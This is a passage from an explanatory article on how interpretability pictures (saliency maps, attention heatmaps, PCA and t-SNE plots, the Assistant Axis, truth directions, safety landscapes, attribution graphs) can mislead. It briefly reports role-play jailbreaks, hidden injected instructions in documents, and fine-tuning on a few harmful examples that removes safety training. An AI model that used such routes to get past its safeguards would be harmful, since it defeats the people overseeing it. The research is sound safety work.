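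They measured the similarity between the old and new maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which check whether the pixels keep the same order of importance. One used the sign of each score (whether a pixel counts for or against the class) and the other ignored it. The last two, a structural similarity index and a comparison of edge directions, are closer to what a viewer would notice.

| Method | What it computes | Effect of random weights |
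| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | effect of a slight change in each pixel | map changed (passed) |
| GradCAM | a coarser map, from gradients at the last convolutional layer | map changed (passed) |
| Guided Backpropagation | gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | no change (failed) |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | no change (failed) |
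| Integrated Gradients, and gradient × input | gradients multiplied by the pixel values or their distance from a baseline | signs scrambled, but the picture still looked plausible |

For the methods in the last row, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible through several stages. The outline remained because these methods multiply the gradient by the input image. In an image of a white handwritten digit on black, for example, the background pixels are 0, so their product with any gradient is also 0, and only the digit can appear in the heatmap, whatever the network has learned.

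Guided Backpropagation produced maps very like those of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even a single layer with random weights can give this effect, because pixels beside an edge activate a different set of units from pixels in a uniform area. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks memorised the training images but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as relevant. The outline of an object in these maps comes from edges in the photograph, though a viewer who sees it will naturally conclude that the network recognised the object.

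Two papers from 2021 qualified this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* found that randomising a model's weights does change the maps from every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified. It suggested that some of the change may be noise, since randomising a network makes its output less smooth. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these images and highlighted the relevant object. The original result therefore depends partly on the images, because almost any map of edges will look right when a picture contains one object on a plain background. This is of little help to someone with an unfamiliar model, who doesn't know in advance which kind of case they have.

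### Why shared credit doesn't predict behaviour

Passing the randomisation test shows that a map depends on the model, but not that a viewer can use the map to predict what the model would do if the input were different. For example, a second model that computes (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 outputs 1 at (1, 1), as the allergy model does, and both have the credit-sharing map (0.5, 0.5). A viewer couldn't tell the two models apart from these maps, yet removing one mention halves the second model's output and leaves the allergy model's output unchanged.

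Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem applies to every method that is complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as a blank image. In a linear method, if the model adds up separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

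In plain terms, choose any score for an input and any way the model might behave when that input changes a little. Some model has both that score and that behaviour, provided the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. The score alone therefore can't reveal the behaviour. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a classifier's output depends on a watermark in an X-ray. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity the guaranteed chance of correctly reporting that there is none. For any rule that uses only the scores,

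specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no such rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

This theorem, like the one by Geirhos and colleagues about generated images, concerns the worst case, so the methods might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on eight standard datasets. They tried to infer from the scores whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, where the trained models were probably simpler, but every method was near chance on images.

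*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs carry overlapping information, as neighbouring words usually do, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can rank such inputs in opposite orders.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. This can take a lot of computation. They calculate that, for ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of real dependences with no false alarms. Passages of text are easier to test because there are fewer of them than pixels in an image, and the question is usually just whether removing one affects the output.

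### The dispute over attention maps

Attention weights only determine how a model mixes information from the words in its context. Heatmaps of these weights became popular because the model already computes the weights, and they appear to show which words it is using. But if two words' internal vectors hold the same information, mixing them 90 to 10 or 10 to 90 gives the same result, even though the two heatmaps look very different.

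Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that a model's attention weights can often be changed substantially without changing its output. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, which read text word by word and were common before transformers. In one example, a model scored a film review 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and its attention map highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace then searched for the most different set of weights that would leave the output unchanged. The new map highlighted "was", and the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random typically moved the score by only 0.006.

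They also compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about baseball and hockey. It was about 0.65 for both sets of texts in a simpler network that kept each word separate. In a recurrent network, the vector at each position can already contain information from the whole text, so a heatmap may highlight the wrong word.

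Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative maps. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, after training, so no actual model produced those maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. It succeeded, but its maps were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found.

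They next tested whether the original weights carried real information. They gave the weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 (out of 1) with the original weights, 0.863 when every word had equal weight, and 0.700 with the weights from the imitating model. The original weights evidently did pick out useful words. They also found tasks where attention hardly mattered. On news articles, a model with equal weights scored 0.960, against 0.964 with normal attention. Shuffling the weights on such a task proves little, because the model does almost as well with equal weights.

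The two sides differed mainly over what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace wanted the map to identify the words responsible for the output, and two incompatible maps can't both do that. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention might offer *an* explanation without being the only one, and that a plausible account can be useful even if it isn't faithful. Jain and Wallace's stricter standard is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what context a model used. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended that anyone who wants scores for input words use a method designed to produce them. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu tested attention maps on people, using only tasks where attention agreed with other measures of importance. They concluded that the maps were still unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance, a finding that concerns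 persuasion and is little evidence about faithfulness. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

Later tests on transformers partly settled the question. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) deleted sentences from the material given to language models and checked which scores predicted the effect. Attention averaged over all heads did nearly as well as their own method on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) then showed that the averaging caused much of the problem. They gave a Phi model a report of an American football game and asked for a kicker's shortest field goal. One head mainly weighted the three distances that appeared in the answer, while others weighted apparently unrelated words.

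They therefore learned a separate coefficient θ for each head, so that a passage *s* receives the score

τ(*s*) = Σ θ*ₕ* *Aₕ*(*s*)

where *Aₕ*(*s*) is the attention that head *h* gives the passage. To set the coefficients they used 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, about 64,000 runs in all. After that, scoring a new answer took less time than a single run of the model. The scores were about as accurate as those of methods that make many deletions for every answer, even on the Phi model, where plain averaging failed. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention in a similar way to predict the effect of removing regions of an image while a model reasons about it. A model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer supplies 1,152 attention values for each region. Attention thus contains good evidence about context, but a raw attention map doesn't show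 it reliably, and researchers needed deletions to find out which heads to believe.

### Tracing an answer to its passages

Language models now often answer from documents that someone has uploaded or a search tool has retrieved. Context attribution gives each passage a score for its effect on a particular statement in the answer. ContextCite, the 2024 method, does this without access to the model's internals beyond the probabilities it assigns to text. It deletes a random half or so of the sentences, records how likely the model still is to produce the original statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

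log-odds of the statement ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *wₙvₙ*

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* was kept and 0 if it was deleted, and *wᵢ* is that sentence's score, which sets its colour in a heatmap. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough to score a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

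Researchers score these methods with further deletions. One measure removes the *k* passages with the highest scores and records the fall in the log-probability of the statement:

drop = log *p*(statement | full context) − log *p*(statement | context without the top *k*)

If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop is log 10, or about 2.3. A bigger drop means the method found more influential passages. The other measure, the linear datamodeling score, is based on how well the passage scores predict the order of the effects of random deletions. Each prediction is the sum of the remaining passages' scores, and the measure equals 1 when the order is perfect.

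Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, applied both measures to four methods. ContextCite's competitors were AttriBoT, a fast approximation to removing passages one at a time, TracLLM, which searches long contexts for influential passages, and TokenShapley, which works on single tokens. The linear datamodeling scores for Llama 3 8B were:

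| Method | Questions on a Wikipedia article | Questions across several documents | News summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The best of these scores are high, and ContextCite still reached 0.77 to 0.90 on the larger Qwen3-32B. But the ranking of methods depends on the measure. The linear datamodeling score closely matches what ContextCite's formula is fitted to do, while the drop after one removal favours methods that remove one passage at a time. On Qwen3-8B, removing AttriBoT's top passage for the Wikipedia questions caused a drop about 60 per cent larger than removing ContextCite's top passage.

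### Passages that matter without showing up

Deletion can miss a relevant sentence when the model could have answered without it. Suppose a software manual states that a certain command works in an old version of a program, and the model learned the same fact in training. Deleting the sentence doesn't change the answer, so the sentence scores near zero, like an irrelevant one.

Trinh and colleagues measured how much this matters by training models on some of the passages later supplied as context. Agreement between the rankings of passages before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rankings should have stayed much the same if the scores reflected only what each passage contributes to a correct answer. The researchers then adapted the methods to label each passage as new to the model or already learned. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared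 with 50 per cent for guessing, as there were equal numbers of both kinds.

Whether the low score is a mistake depends on what "used" means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count it as a success when ContextCite credits no passage for a statement that the model produced from memory. Trinh and colleagues worry that a system will then discard the passage a reader needs to verify the answer. Both positions make sense, but one colour on a heatmap can't show both whether the model relied on a passage and whether the passage supports the answer. Looking inside the model may eventually help. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared internal representations with and without the context and found traces of exposure in training that the output didn't reveal. They caution that these traces don't prove which source the model used for any individual answer.

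Redundant passages cause the same problem as the two mentions of the allergy. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, context improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy on cybersecurity questions. The passage ContextCite ranked highest recovered 57 per cent of that improvement on its own, but removing it from the full context lost only 7 per cent, presumably because other passages or the model's memory could make up for it.

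A heatmap can also understate the importance of part of the prompt when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Suppose a model copies "the user is allergic to peanuts" into its notes and later relies on the note. If the software deletes the original line from the prompt but keeps the notes, the answer stays the same, so the original line looks unimportant. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing influence from the prompt through the model's earlier text to the answer, and adding up the contributions along each path.

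### How far context can be drawn faithfully

A heatmap can accurately show how much less likely a model would be to make a particular statement without a particular passage. This is narrower than showing "what the model used", but anyone who can run the model can check it by deleting the passage. The caption has to say what the colours measure, because they look the same for gradients, shared credit, attention and deletions. It should also warn that a highlighted passage may not support the answer. If a model misreads a sentence and gets a date wrong, the heatmap should highlight that sentence because it caused the error, and a reader who mistakes the highlighting for a citation will trust the wrong date more.

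A heatmap is better evidence that a model used a passage than that it ignored one. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. A pale passage may be irrelevant, but it may also repeat another passage, match something the model learned in training, or have influenced the answer through the model's notes. Designers can account for at least the repeated passages by testing deletions in groups. The two mentions of the allergy could then share one colour and a bracket, to show that the recommendation changes only when both are deleted.

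## Flat maps of high-dimensional space, and alignment drawn as a place on them

A heatmap takes its layout from the text or photograph it colours, but software has to compute the layout of a flat map. Each point usually stands for an activation, and dimensionality reduction places it on the page by replacing the activation's thousands of coordinates with two or three. Some researchers have used this method to draw alignment as a place, with a model's normal helpful behaviour in one region and less desirable behaviour elsewhere. Viewers of such a map tend to assume that nearby points are similar and distant ones different, which is only sometimes true.

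### Why a flat map must distort

In three dimensions, four points can all be at distance 1 from each other, as the corners of a pyramid with four triangular faces. A flat drawing can't keep all six distances equal. If the points are drawn as a square with side 1, four distances are right, but the two diagonals are 1.41. If they are drawn as an equilateral triangle with side 1 and the fourth point at its centre, three distances are right and the other three are 0.58. Each drawing suggests a structure that the data don't have. The square seems to show two pairs of opposites, and the triangle seems to show a central point with three others around it.

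A space of *k* dimensions can hold at most *k* + 1 points that are all the same distance from one another, so a plane can hold three and a space of 7,168 dimensions can hold 7,169. Distances between points also tend to become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) point out in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the points in many real high-dimensional datasets are nearly equidistant.

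### Three ways to place the points

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each point's projections onto the first two directions give its position on the page. If the variances along four components are 5, 3, 1 and 1, a plot of the first two shows 8 of the 10 units of variance, or 80 per cent. The four equidistant points vary equally in all three directions, so any flat view shows two-thirds of their variance and the choice of view is arbitrary.

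A PCA plot is a projection, like a shadow, so it can bring points closer together but never push them farther apart. A wide gap on the plot is therefore also a gap in the data, but two points that touch on it may still be far apart in a direction it leaves out. The axes are directions in activation space, so researchers can steer a model along them.

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives up on distances and tries to keep neighbours together. For each point *i*, it divides a total of 1 among all the other points according to how close they are:

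*P*(*j* | *i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between points *i* and *j*. The shares fall so steeply with distance that the nearest neighbours receive nearly all of the total. The mapmaker sets the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours should count, and the software chooses each σᵢ to match. It then computes similar shares for the points on the page, using a formula that falls more gently with distance. Finally, it moves those points until the two sets of shares agree as closely as possible.

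UMAP, a newer method, links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points by pulling linked ones together and pushing the rest apart.

| Method | What it mainly keeps | What a viewer can't read from the plot | What the mapmaker chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | variation along the widest directions | whether overlapping points are really close | the data, their scaling, the components to draw |
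| t-SNE | near neighbours | how far apart the groups are | perplexity, starting positions, size of each move |
| UMAP | near neighbours | distances between groups, orientation | number of neighbours, minimum spacing, starting positions |

The choices in the last column can change the picture greatly. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, found that t-SNE shows local structure very well but, when used naively, often misrepresents the overall arrangement. They recommend taking the starting positions from PCA and measuring similarity at several scales. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that each run of UMAP can give a slightly different plot and that the distances between groups of cells are meaningless.

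### The elephant and the exaggerated clusters

The sharpest dispute about these maps comes from biology, where researchers use them to sort cells by the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes severe distortion, which makes the maps counterproductive for exploring data. They forced cell data into the shape of an elephant to argue that t-SNE and UMAP plots are just as arbitrary.

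Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that this conclusion depended on inadequate measures of quality. They agreed that the maps don't preserve distances. But they also measured whether neighbours stayed neighbours and whether cells of one type stayed together, and found that the maps carry useful biological information.

Bergam and colleagues have since proved how far t-SNE can exaggerate. Suppose the squared distance between two points is 1 if they belong to the same cluster and 9 if they don't, so points in different clusters are three times as far apart. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76, a difference of 0.4 per cent, so the clusters practically disappear. But the addition multiplies the top of the fraction in the t-SNE formula and every term at the bottom by the same factor, exp(−1000 / 2σᵢ²). This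 factor cancels, so the shares and the map stay the same.

A dataset's clusters can be weakened without changing its t-SNE plot by giving every point a dimension of its own and shifting it the same amount along that dimension. Bergam and colleagues did something similar to a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The altered version had far weaker clusters, but its t-SNE plot was almost impossible to tell from the original's. They also proved that every plot t-SNE can produce, however dramatic its clusters, can come from data whose points are as close to equidistant as one likes. When they changed the distances among 200 equidistant points in various ways, by no more than about 1 per cent, the plots differed strikingly. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same data.

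Flat maps can also hide real outliers, a failure that may matter more to someone looking for rare, dangerous states in a model. In a sample of 5,050 financial accounts, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent accounts apart from the others, while t-SNE mixed them in. Bergam and colleagues also mapped a language model's vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. When they added about 1,100 outliers, the topic clusters on the map still looked intact, although a third of the vectors now lay far from those of the articles.

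The proofs and the defence of the maps are compatible. In the altered cell data, the pairs of points kept their order from nearest to farthest, and only the differences between their distances shrank. The t-SNE plot therefore showed the correct neighbours but misrepresented how separate the groups were. If the added distance is just noise, ignoring it is an advantage. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) had already proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that the method recovers well-separated clusters. A visible cluster is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but the plot alone can't show how strong the cluster is.

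This supports using the maps to explore data and then testing what they suggest. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) likewise advises researchers to check by experiment anything they find with UMAP. However, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use such plots to confirm conclusions as well as to look for them. Someone who maps a neural network can test what they find unusually directly, by steering the model along an axis of the map.

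### The assistant at one end of an axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) drew a map on which a chatbot's normal character has a location. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of another AI model, they listed 275 roles, such as *consultant*, *jester* and *ghost*, and wrote five instructions for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 responses per role. After discarding responses in which the model had not taken on the role, they averaged the activations for the rest to get a vector for each role. PCA on these vectors produced the map.

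They then placed the default assistant on it, using activations from responses the model gave as itself. The assistant was at one extreme of the first component, within 3 per cent of the edge, but in the middle part of each of the next nine. Roles such as *evaluator* and *reviewer* lay near the assistant's end, and *bard* and *leviathan* lay at the other. The order of the roles along the first component was similar in all three models. The default assistant was not used to determine the components, so its position at the edge is a finding about the models and these roles.

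The published picture shows Llama's roles on three axes, but it takes 19 components to account for 70 per cent of the variance among them. The picture therefore leaves out more than 30 per cent of that variance. Reaching 70 per cent takes 4 components for Gemma and 8 for Qwen. Lu and colleagues also measured activations on 18,777 responses to messages from real chats. All the persona components together accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance, and the rest probably reflected the content and wording of the responses. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses these results and calls persona space "remarkably low-dimensional". That is fair for a few hundred points in a space of thousands of dimensions, but it doesn't mean that a flat map captures most of the variation.

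The researchers also supplied much of the map's meaning by naming each axis based on the roles at its two ends. They were confident in their names for the first axis, but they put question marks after those for the third, such as "Solitary ↔ Relational?" for Gemma. The points are coloured from red to blue by their position on the Assistant Axis, a separate direction that the researchers calculated by subtracting the average role vector from the default assistant's activation. This calculation puts the assistant at one end of the axis. The Assistant Axis is also close to the first component, so the colours largely repeat what the positions show.

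Steering provides better evidence than the picture. When the researchers pushed the models away from the assistant's end, the models more often claimed to be the character they were playing. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo when asked where it came from. When pushed further, the models tended to write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering them towards the assistant's end reduced harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get around their safeguards.

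Lu and colleagues also tried an intervention that they call activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the formula adds 3 units along the axis. If the projection is 7, the formula leaves the activation unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once cut the rate of harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

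The axis is therefore part of how these models behave, but a position on it does not measure alignment. The *angel* and *demon* roles are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Across thousands of role-play prompts, the correlation between a model's position in one turn and the rate of harmful answers in the next was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The position also depended heavily on what the user had just said, so it reflects the current conversation as well as the model's general disposition. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant's end, while emotional disclosures and questions about its inner life moved it away.

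### Other roles and languages give other maps

*The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to a different set of 75 roles. These ranged from individuals, such as a worried parent, through organisations to national and global actors, such as the president of the World Bank. The first component now ran from individual to institution, and in Qwen3-8B accounted for 52.6 per cent of the variance among roles. The default assistant lay near the middle of the range rather than at one end.

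Qin and colleagues found the same arrangement in Qwen3-32B, which Lu and colleagues had also mapped. The same assistant is at the edge of one map and in the interior of the other because PCA finds the widest variation in whatever data it receives, and researchers chose the roles in that data. Both axes can be real. When Qin and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards the institutional end, its answers to questions that invited personal advice rose from 2.00 to 3.17 on a five-point scale of how institutional they were. Qwen3-8B changed less, from 2.17 to 2.67. The institutional end is no closer to alignment than the individual end, but a designer could easily suggest otherwise by colouring one end green.

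The Assistant Axis also varies with the language of the conversation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate extractions in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so chance variation in the samples doesn't explain the gap.

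With thresholds calibrated on English, the model's ordinary state in all 30 other languages fell below the cap. A map with an English "safe zone" would show an ordinary Swahili conversation as a departure from the assistant. The effect on behaviour was much smaller than the geometry suggests. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the assistant in nine languages, it gave harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often with each language's own axis than with the English one.

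*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses the same kind of direction more modestly, as a scale for measuring how far steering moves a model between the assistant and role-play. It does not treat this as the unique direction for the assistant persona. That is a sensible limit for any display built on such an axis, including charts that show users a chatbot's traits.

### Plots of true and false statements

A plot that separated truth from falsehood could help judge alignment, because it might reveal when a model says something it represents as false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They plotted the first two PCA components, using the truth labels only to colour the points. True and false statements formed separate groups in the 13-billion-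 and 70-billion-parameter models.

People added the colours to a separation that was already in the activations. However, the researchers had built each dataset so that its statements varied little in topic or sentence structure, which gave truth a good chance of dominating the first components. The share of variance shown in such a plot applies only to that dataset, so even a high figure would not mean that truth is a major part of what the model represents in ordinary text. When the researchers took activations from the last word instead of the full stop, the points sometimes grouped by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" formed one cluster whether or not they were true.

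The axes did not always agree between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*" separated in opposite directions, so the true side for one was the false side for the other. In the largest model, they separated in the same direction. The axes for statements about cities and for their negations were nearly at right angles in one layer. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature, such as a close association between two words, may be mixed in with truth. The close association between "Beijing" and "China" goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China".

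They also tested whether the model used these activations. They ran a model on a true statement about Toronto, then copied some of its activations into a run on the false one about Chicago. This moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Further interventions made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The directions with the strongest effects came from subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

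These experiments used short statements outside any conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning as a conversation develops. Working mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, they trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers. When they told the model that it was "opposite day", the two groups swapped sides. They then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, to find a direction that would stay stable when the model was merely told to answer wrongly.

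That direction also flipped, but only for some questions. During a conversation about the model's own consciousness, its representations of basic scientific facts stayed roughly in place, but for a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the answer that had been on the factual side moved to the other side. This happened even when the researchers replayed a conversation produced by another model, but the effect was much weaker when the context was clearly labelled as a science-fiction story. Steering along a single direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

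Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change because the model takes on a role cued by the conversation. In that case, the "true" region of a plot may contain whatever counts as true for the current role. If a user drew the model into a delusion, the model's false statements could then appear in the true region. Even a stable truth direction would only separate the true statements a model processes from the false ones. Detecting a lie would also require knowing whether the model was asserting the statement or quoting it.

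### Safety landscapes over the weights

All these maps show activations. Landscape plots instead show what happens when researchers change the weights. Each point is a complete altered model, and its height is a score from a test of behaviour:

*f*(α, β) = *S*(θ + α*d*₁ + β*d*₂)

Here θ is the full list of the original weights, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are two directions in the space of weights, and α and β set how far to move along each. The original model is at the centre, where α and β are both 0.

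Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, drew such plots for four open models, using random directions scaled to match the size of the weights in each layer. For *S* they used the percentage of 80 harmful requests that a model failed to refuse, so lower was safer. With 20 steps along each axis, one plot required about 400 altered models and 32,000 responses. The models stayed about as safe as the original within a region around the centre, which the researchers called the safety basin, but almost immediately lost their safety beyond it.

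The landscape's shape depends on how Peng and colleagues measured *S*. Their software counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain key phrases. One model without safety training received credit for refusals because it repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, which contained those phrases. The choice of requests mattered even more. When Peng and colleagues switched to prompts designed to defeat Llama 2's safeguards, some slightly altered models were much safer than the original. The original model was at the bottom of a basin for ordinary harmful requests, but on higher ground for these prompts. The edge of the basin also depends on a choice, because the formal definition in *AsFT* (2025) includes a threshold for what counts as safe.

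The basin is also a misleading guide to how robust a model's safety is. After training on just ten harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-chat went from refusing almost everything to complying with 90 per cent of the 80 requests. Peng and colleagues explain that random directions can't show such a change, because they are nearly at right angles to the path that training takes. They therefore drew another plot, with the line from the original model to the retrained one as one of its directions. On that plot, training on 100 harmful examples moved the model out of the basin, but adding 100 safe examples to the harmful ones kept it inside. They conclude that a model stays safe as long as training keeps it in the basin. This is close to true by definition, since the basin is the region where models pass the test.

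A random plot shows very little of the training path. In a space of *n* dimensions, a random plane captures on average 2/*n* of the squared length of a step in any fixed direction. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 0.0000000003. The square root of this is about 0.00002, so a training step of length 1 would typically appear on the plot as a movement of about 0.00002. A model could therefore lose its safety training while its point on the plot hardly moved from the centre.

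Testing random directions supports claims about random changes to a model's weights. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) established with 99 per cent confidence that, for small changes to Qwen2.5-7B, more than 90 per cent of directions leave its safety score intact. Forty-four random draws are enough for this level of confidence, because if 10 per cent of directions were harmful, the chance that none of the draws would be harmful is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1 per cent. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of weights.

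Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction, and found that the basin became a cliff along it. In Qwen2.5-7B, further training on data similar to the original gave a landscape much like the random one, whereas training on harmful examples quickly destroyed safety but left the model's mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. A random landscape can give good evidence that a model will remain safe if someone rounds its weights or adds a little noise to them. It doesn't give the same assurance about further training, which calculates the changes to the weights that will alter the model's answers rather than picking directions at random.

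## Diagrams of the steps behind an answer, and written descriptions as a rival

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one output on one prompt, with boxes for features and arrows for the influence of one feature on another. It is meant to show what produced an activation and what the model did with it, whereas a flat map shows only where the activation lies. Anthropic introduced the method in two papers in March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues). Anthropic researchers have since developed a rival approach, in which software describes an activation in words.

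### How an attribution graph is made

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a block of neurons that processes the information at each token. To make an attribution graph, researchers first replace the neurons with more readable features. They do this by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder predicts the neuron blocks' outputs from their inputs, rather than rebuilding its own input as a sparse autoencoder does, so its features can stand in for part of the computation.

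The substitute is imperfect. In one test model, a version that relied on the features alone chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. For each prompt, the software therefore adds an error term wherever the features fall short, so that the totals match the original run exactly. It also copies the attention weights from that run and holds them fixed. The direct influence of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is then a simple product:

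influence of *s* on *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the source's activation on this prompt and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection. As an invented example, suppose a feature for "rhymes with *grab it*" has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.8 to a feature for "rabbit", while a feature for "carrot" has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5. They contribute 2.4 and 1.0, and error terms contribute another 0.6. The rabbit feature then gets 60 per cent of its input from the rhyme, 25 per cent from the carrot and 15 per cent from unidentified sources.

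Even a short prompt activates far too many features to draw, so the software works backwards from the answer to find the important ones. If "rabbit" supplies half of the input to the answer, and the rhyme supplies 60 per cent of the input to "rabbit", that route carries 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. The software adds up all of a feature's routes and discards the features with the smallest totals. Ameisen and colleagues typically kept about a tenth of the nodes (the boxes) and about 80 per cent of the explained influence. That figure measures influence within the substitute model on that one prompt, not the share of the original model's computation that the diagram explains.

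People then name the remaining features and merge those that seem to do the same job into one box.

| Step | Who or what does it | What the picture can lose or add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace neurons with features | computed, at a size people choose | concepts for which the transcoder has no feature |
| Measure influence on one prompt | computed | the reason each attention head chose the tokens it did |
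| Prune weak links | computed, at a threshold people choose | many small influences that matter together |
| Group and name features | human judgement, often with help from a model | labels that are too broad, too narrow or wrong |
| Choose which graphs to publish | human judgement | an impression that most graphs are this clear |

### A rhyme chosen before the line

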